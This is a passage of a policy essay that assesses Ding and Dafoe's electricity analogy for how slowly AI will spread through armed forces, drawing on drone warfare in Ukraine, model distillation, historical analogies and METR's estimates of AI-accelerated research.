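Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as a case study and sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. One technical problem is that the best object-recognition models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on the small processors a drone can carry than in the laboratory.

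Many of the other obstacles have little to do with the technology. The US Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept praising the pairing and ended it only in 2025. The Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered hundreds. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

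These are the complementary changes in organisation, skill and trust that Ding and Dafoe expect to take a long time. Steckler's study isn't an independent test of their theory, because he works at GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, and builds on Ding's work. He acknowledges that autonomous drones are among the hardest cases and that software alone is easier to build and spread.

Software has indeed spread faster. In "Losing the War of the Future," published in *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes that the Pentagon has given three million people access to language models and that more than a million have used them. Some hardware has been deployed quickly too. An American firm won a contract in summer 2025 for the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and it was flying in combat less than a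 year later.

The evidence so far suggests that armed forces will take a long time to reorganise around AI, but not to start using it. This is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's theory, which predicts a long delay only in reorganisation. Armed forces also began using electricity long before they reorganised around it.

### Do drones in Ukraine count against the theory?

Scharre writes that drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. Steckler finds that most of these drones are only as good as their human pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. A growing number of drones avoid signal jamming without AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable. The casualties would be strong evidence against Ding and Dafoe if AI were responsible for them, because an AI weapon would then have changed the war within a few years.

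AI matters most in the last part of a drone's flight. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue to a target the pilot has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the link. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that average pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time and elite ones up to 75 per cent. With AI guidance, the rate exceeded 80 per cent after about half an hour of training. Steckler cites a 2025 study that found a similar improvement in how often drones reach their target, though he notes that their precision remains low. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300.

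A four- or fivefold increase in a weapon's hit rate counts against the prediction that AI will matter less in weapons than elsewhere. Ding and Dafoe expected AI to affect weapons, as electricity affected naval fire control, but they thought its effects elsewhere would be larger. There is no common measure for comparing a drone that hits more often with a headquarters that finds targets faster, so the evidence from Ukraine and Iran does not settle whether AI matters more in weapons or elsewhere.

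The rapid spread of piloted drones is less of a problem for the theory, because Ding and Dafoe treat drones as a narrower technology than AI, much as they distinguish the submarine from electricity. But Ukraine's experience suggests that the time between invention and adoption isn't fixed. Testing and approving an unmanned system there took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a total war to remove many American obstacles too, but not the shortage of domestic batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip.

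### Forecasts and engineers

Officials have often misjudged how armed forces would use drones and AI. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre argued against investing in more unmanned aircraft. Ukrainian commanders at first thought small piloted drones were too crude. Many people expected swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves, but these are still immature. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called their progress "overstated".

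Other forecasts were good. Michael Horowitz, who had served in the Pentagon under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that the case for using autonomy to defeat jamming had been obvious for decades. Before the war with Iran, Ding and Dafoe named intelligence and decision support as important uses of AI. The evidence therefore gives some support to their pessimism about forecasting, but that pessimism is more justified for particular devices and dates than for broad kinds of use.

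Ding and Dafoe favour a wide base of engineers because armed forces must adapt general models to many particular tasks. Steckler likewise wants technical specialists in combat units as well as at headquarters. He expects the Army's new career path for AI officers to produce too few specialists because it requires graduate study. His argument supports the need for engineers, but not the claim that they matter more than leading researchers. Adding a model from a single frontier company reportedly raised Maven's output from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, which suggests that a few exceptional researchers can matter a great deal. There is not yet enough evidence to settle the question, which would require comparing armed forces that draw on different kinds of talent.

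### Is AI narrowing the gaps between armed forces?

Scharre makes a strong case for the levelling effect. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the Shahed drone it shoots down costs $35,000 or less. By June the United States had used roughly half of its Patriot missiles.

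AI models spread quickly as well. Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to reproduce much of the behaviour of a model that had cost $82,000 to train. Elbaum reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months in October 2025. Scharre expects every armed force and armed group to get tools like those the United States used in Iran.

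Horowitz has also become more definite about cheap precision weapons. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says these weapons could transform the military balance because so many countries now have at least simple versions. He told ChinaTalk that American companies might lead in AI while their government adopted it slowly, and that China might develop it later but adopt it faster. Chatham House (2026) suggests that the boom in defence AI could help smaller and middle powers catch up.

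Most of this evidence concerns access, which Ding and Dafoe distinguish from adoption. Iran did its damage with cheap missiles and drones, so its success is poor evidence about the effects of AI. Scharre himself argues that which armed force first learns to use a model matters more than which country first develops it. He compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because using advanced models on a large scale takes enormous data centres. Modern War Institute similarly expects the advantage to go to countries with computing power, talent and organisations that can adopt AI quickly, since ideas about AI spread freely.

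That is close to the industrial dependency hypothesis, but it doesn't necessarily favour the United States. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market and more than 80 per cent of the world market. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive", because the United States restricts Chinese components in weapons. Ukraine builds four million drones a year with cheap labour and many Chinese parts, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Ferguson argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors.

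Ties between armed forces and AI companies matter too. Ding and Dafoe cited evidence that these ties were weak in China and that Russia had hardly any civilian AI sector. American ties have also been unreliable. Google left the Maven project after staff protests in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The evidence supports the claims that industry matters and that access to AI models and cheap weapons is becoming more equal. It is not yet clear whether AI will reinforce the existing balance of power. The United States leads in advanced chips and AI companies, while China leads in the manufacturing that cheap drones require. If drones matter more than data centres, Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that the United States could lose ground.

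### Could one capability be decisive?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons. This view most directly challenges Ding and Dafoe, who expect the effect to come from many improvements added together. The argument for it is that a sufficiently powerful capability would not need to spread through an armed force, because a small team could use it at once, without new doctrine or thousands of trained engineers.

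The most ambitious form of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and improves itself. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead in such a system could be decisive, but that adoption matters more if AI remains uneven and eventually reaches limits. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognition within about a decade and to disrupt war immediately and totally.

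Cyberattack is a more concrete candidate. Scharre reports that Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the release of their latest models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for fear that people would use them for cyberattacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic works with several leading technology companies to find and fix software weaknesses with its model before such abilities spread. OpenAI lets thousands of verified security experts use its tools for defence. The companies evidently take the danger seriously, but their precautions don't show that such a model could decide a war.

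Horowitz rejects the search for an AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon. He told ChinaTalk that people who search for one assume that advanced AI will arrive in a single breakthrough and that governments will adopt it as soon as it exists. In 2025 he also doubted that anyone could easily break into a well-defended network.

Any lead may also be short. Scharre quotes an April 2026 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the best cyber capabilities of the time would be widely available within 12 to 18 months. If he is right, lasting dominance is less likely, but a year's lead could still matter in a war. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether Schmidt or Ding and Dafoe are right. Electricity never produced the death ray that people expected, but the theory does not rule out a general-purpose technology producing one decisive weapon among its many uses.

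### Why success in commerce may not carry over to war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) agrees that armed forces will rely more and more on civilian technology and skills, but he doubts that AI which works well in business will work well in battle. He argues that machine learning makes predictions from data, and that as predictions become easier to make, good data and human judgement about goals become more valuable. A ride-sharing company has both, because it has records of many past trips and knows what it wants. In war, data are scarce and misleading, the enemy changes its behaviour to defeat the system, and people disagree about the goal.

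Lindsay considers whether war meets eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, from a list by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. They include plenty of data, clear feedback and a problem that doesn't change quickly. He thinks war easily meets only one, a tolerance for error, and even that varies. He therefore expects AI to help most in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, where military work resembles civilian work. Ding and Dafoe name some of the same uses. However, they expect AI to spread across armed forces eventually, while Lindsay expects the conditions of war to keep limiting it.

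Some recent evidence supports Lindsay. Steckler reports that the US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its findings. If those reports are right, faster processing made bad data more dangerous. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory, which is a question of judgement in Lindsay's sense.

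Terminal guidance is counterevidence, since it works in one of the most heavily jammed places in the world, but the task is narrow and a person still chooses the target. Lindsay also wrote before armed forces had put language models into their targeting systems, and these models do a wider range of work than the prediction tools he had in mind. The evidence supports his account of where AI is useful first, but it cannot yet show how long the limits will last.

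If Lindsay is right, a strong civilian AI industry gives an armed force less of an advantage than a strong electrical industry did. An electric motor works much the same way in a coastal fort as in a factory, but a model trained on peacetime data may fail against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

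## How much can a historical analogy prove about AI?

Ding and Dafoe's predictions depend on a comparison between AI and one earlier technology. Many AI governance researchers argue in the same way. They choose a past case, work out what caused its outcome, and argue that AI shares the cause and so will have a similar outcome. In "Engines of Power" the case is electricity, which took decades to bring its main benefits because people first had to make other inventions, reorganise their work and learn new skills. Historians can check most of this for electricity, but nobody can fully check it for AI yet because most of AI's history is still to come.

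Whether a historical analogy is strong enough depends on its purpose. A case can suggest a hypothesis if it makes an idea worth testing, and a single clear instance can show that something is possible. A forecast requires much more, because the old cause must still work with roughly its old strength and nothing new can cancel it out. Ding and Dafoe use electricity for all three purposes. It gave them the hypothesis that AI will change armed forces slowly, and it shows that a very important technology can take decades to do so. Their date in the 2050s is a forecast, and the comparison supports it least. In the preprint, they call their analysis "an initial guide".

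Politicians have often used analogies less carefully. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that American leaders deciding to fight in Vietnam in 1965 used analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate whether a policy would work. Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea saw one state attacking another and expected American force to succeed again. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War, so they avoided the harshest attacks on North Vietnam. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu but lost the argument against escalation. Khong found that leaders tended to pick analogies for superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

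People who compare AI with older technologies run the same risk. Someone who thinks of the atomic bomb will ask which country gets AI first, while someone who thinks of electricity will ask which country uses it most widely.

### What nuclear and electrical history recommend

Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons in AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several recommend controlling advanced chips much as governments control enriched uranium. Others propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or safety rules under which developers must show that risks stay below a set level. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They suggest that rival countries could deter each other from seeking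 dominance through superintelligence if each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

Scholars have drawn different lessons from the same nuclear history. Before the atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success, though he probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until the last moment and count on secrecy to give them time. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. All of these lessons could be right, but a policymaker who had read only one would have an incomplete picture.

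The early regulation of electricity is a better precedent for standards and inspection than for restricting access. In the late 1880s overhead wires killed several people in New York, and the city made companies put the wires underground. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the public alarm to call for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. Much of the practical regulation came from fire insurers, who wrote wiring rules and supported Underwriters Laboratories, which published a list of approved fittings in 1898. In Britain, where many small suppliers had kept electricity expensive, government control helped it spread after Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid.

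A government that followed this example would expect accidents to create brief opportunities for new rules, and companies to use those opportunities against one another. It would work with insurers and standards bodies as well as negotiate treaties. But early electrical accidents killed one or two people at a time, so wiring codes offer little guidance to a government that fears a single AI system could kill thousands.

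AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the nuclear comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and none of its ingredients is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their models widely available. AI's strategic value also rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

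AI Frontiers recommends learning from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration instead. Those comparisons are analogies too, and aircraft and medicines also differ from AI in many ways. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. Its objections are therefore strong when applied to the AI of 2025, but they will not persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon.

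Using several cases makes it easier to see which lessons depend on the choice of case. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered the internet, encryption and genetic engineering alongside nuclear technology. Choosing a case that fits the question also helps. In other work, Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and Dafoe and Zaidi studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The plan failed, but it shows that great powers can seriously discuss giving up control of a powerful technology, and for that purpose the difference between software and a bomb doesn't matter much.

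### Should researchers give up analogies?

In his 2024 essay "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies", Matthew Barnett objects that people usually choose analogies because they are persuasive, without showing that AI has the property the analogy depends on. Someone who dislikes the conclusion can find another analogy that supports the opposite. Barnett would prefer people to study AI directly.

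Electricity is one of many possible analogies for AI. Hatz, citing a 2023 review of AI metaphors by Matthijs Maas, mentions the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Barnett's objection is stronger against Ding and Dafoe's date than against their general argument. They list the properties of a general-purpose technology and argue that AI has them, but a technology can be pervasive, keep improving and depend on complementary innovations without taking forty years to pay off.

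Hatz argues that many uses of analogies don't require a close match. Cold War theories of deterrence give people a vocabulary for describing rivalry in AI, even where the rivalry works differently. Finding out that nuclear inspections would not work for software is useful in itself, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold proposals now. This is a good defence of using history to suggest ideas or show what is possible, but it doesn't extend to forecasts, which do need a close match. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining nuclear history in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample leans towards people who had already found the comparison useful.

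Another objection is that AI is too varied to compare with anything. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military uses from target recommendation to office work and argue that people should name the particular system they mean. GAMECHANGER, for example, helps Pentagon staff search defence policies. It mainly finds documents instead of writing them, so it avoids many of the problems of other language models, and it raises different concerns from a drone that picks its own targets.

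Ding and Dafoe would agree with much of this. Wood and colleagues themselves quote Scharre, who describes AI as an enabling technology like electricity, and the preprint notes that armed forces will find some uses of AI easier to adopt than others, just as searchlights and radio made different demands on them. But if each use spreads at its own pace, a single date for "AI" is at best a rough average. An armed force could, for example, use AI in every office by 2030 and still be debating autonomous weapons in 2060.

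### Could AI shorten its own delay?

AI might supply some of what it needs in order to spread, because it can write software and explain how to use it, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory or train an electrician. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues on Ding's 2024 book about economic power, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly, which could make its "own self-replication" the main driver of its diffusion. If so, the delay seen with electricity would be a poor guide to AI's spread in armed forces as well.

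The best evidence that AI speeds up technical work comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

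METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that research has sped up but thinks AI deserves less of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

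software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI increased labour tenfold while computing power stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. If both grew in proportion, labour would account for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80 per cent gives AI about 44 per cent of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

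Computing power complements AI much as machine tools complemented electric motors. AI also spreads unusually easily in an AI company, because the staff understand the technology and most of their work is already digital. A doubling of speed at Anthropic therefore doesn't imply the same in a navy.

METR's tests of public models show a similar divide between kinds of work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, and found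 that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Progress is less impressive on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may narrow.

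With these findings, we can consider how far AI could remove each of Ding and Dafoe's three causes of delay.

AI needs complementary innovations as much as electricity did, but many of them are software, such as programs that connect old databases or convert sensor data into a usable form. AI can already write much of this software. AI also reaches most users over the existing internet, whereas electricity companies had to run new wires into every building. Physical complements will take longer. AI may help engineers design a better battery or a small processor for a drone, but someone still has to find the minerals, build the factory and produce the parts. Armed forces also can't rely on the internet where an enemy is jamming their signals.

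Electricity demanded new skills throughout a navy. In 1899 Congress merged the US Navy's engineers with its line officers because every officer now had to be something of an engineer. AI could greatly reduce the need for new technical skills, because people can instruct a language model in ordinary English and it can write programs that they could not write themselves. They still need to recognise its mistakes. Wood and colleagues warn that a model summarising military rules might replace a legal term with a similar-looking one that has a different legal meaning. They also cite research showing that as few as 250 pieces of poisoned training data can compromise a model. An armed force might therefore need fewer programmers but more people who can test a system and judge its answers.

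**Reorganisation** is the hardest obstacle for AI to remove. The preprint quotes one political scientist's view that it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to make the US Navy fully adopt radio. On this account, senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority, so better radios would not have settled the dispute.

AI can help with parts of military reorganisation. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Gamebreaker, a programme that used AI to look for weaknesses in commercial war games and find strategies that commanders might miss. But commanders would still have to decide whether a tactic that works in a game would work against a real enemy, and who should have the authority to use it. Writing doctrine, the principles by which armed forces fight, resembles the tasks that METR's models did badly on, because success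 is hard to define and the real test may not come until a war.

Procurement and trust also depend on institutions. Ukraine now approves unmanned systems far faster than it did before 2022 because of the war, not because AI had improved. Rapid progress in AI could even slow adoption. If a new model arrives every few months, a ship's captain who has learned when to trust one version may have to start again with the next. Electricity was easier to learn to trust because current from one power station works much like current from another, while two AI models can give different answers to the same question.

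A calculation shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose AI would take until 2052, another 26 years, to transform armed forces if it did nothing to speed up its own adoption. If AI instead makes a share *s* of the remaining work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the remaining delay is 26 × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) years. The shares in the table are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

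| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Years left if that work is twice as fast | Years left if it is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 23 | 20 |
| Half | 20 | 14 |
| Four-fifths | 16 | 7 |

If AI can speed up only half the work, the delay can't fall below 13 years, however capable AI becomes. If it can speed up four-fifths, the change could come in the 2030s. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. Officers could revise doctrine while engineers wrote software, which would save more time. The calculation also assumes people do the work AI can't speed up at their usual pace, and a major war could change that.

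Ding and Dafoe's mechanism probably applies to AI, but more strongly to some causes of delay than to others. AI can already reduce the delay from writing software and learning to use it. There is much less evidence that AI can shorten the time a ministry takes to approve a weapon or a service takes to redistribute authority. A forecast leaves out this difference if it copies electricity's forty-year timeline or assumes that armed forces will change as fast as AI models improve.

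### What researchers can take from the article, and what to add

Other researchers could copy several parts of Ding and Dafoe's approach. They define a general-purpose technology before deciding whether AI is one, and they explain why it should spread slowly instead of just listing similarities. They also include a contrast case, the submarine, to check whether their findings are specific to electricity. The submarine was an imperfect choice, but most people who use analogies don't include a contrast case.

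Ding and Dafoe also state scope conditions, the circumstances in which they expect their findings to hold. They note that the lessons of electricity apply to AI only if the two technologies are similar enough, and if military competition and the international system today are similar enough to those of the late nineteenth century. But they don't say which differences would matter most, or how much, and they don't work out whether the autonomy of some AI systems would shorten the delay. A more useful scope condition would be that the forecast fails if AI can do most of the work of adapting an armed force to AI. Researchers could then track how much of that work AI can do.

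The biggest omission in "Engines of Power" is a second general-purpose technology to compare with electricity. Zaidi and Dafoe warned in their study of the Baruch Plan about drawing conclusions from a single case, and the same warning applies here. Computers would be the obvious addition. They run on software, which people can copy cheaply, so they resemble AI more closely than electricity does. The American armed forces also paid for much of the early work on computers, so studying them would let researchers test whether civilian industry still matters most when the military starts out ahead.

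Researchers should also look for a general-purpose technology that spread through armed forces quickly, because one clear example would show that a long delay isn't inevitable. The internal combustion engine would be a good first case to study, since it powered lorries, tanks and aircraft in war within about thirty years of the first petrol cars.
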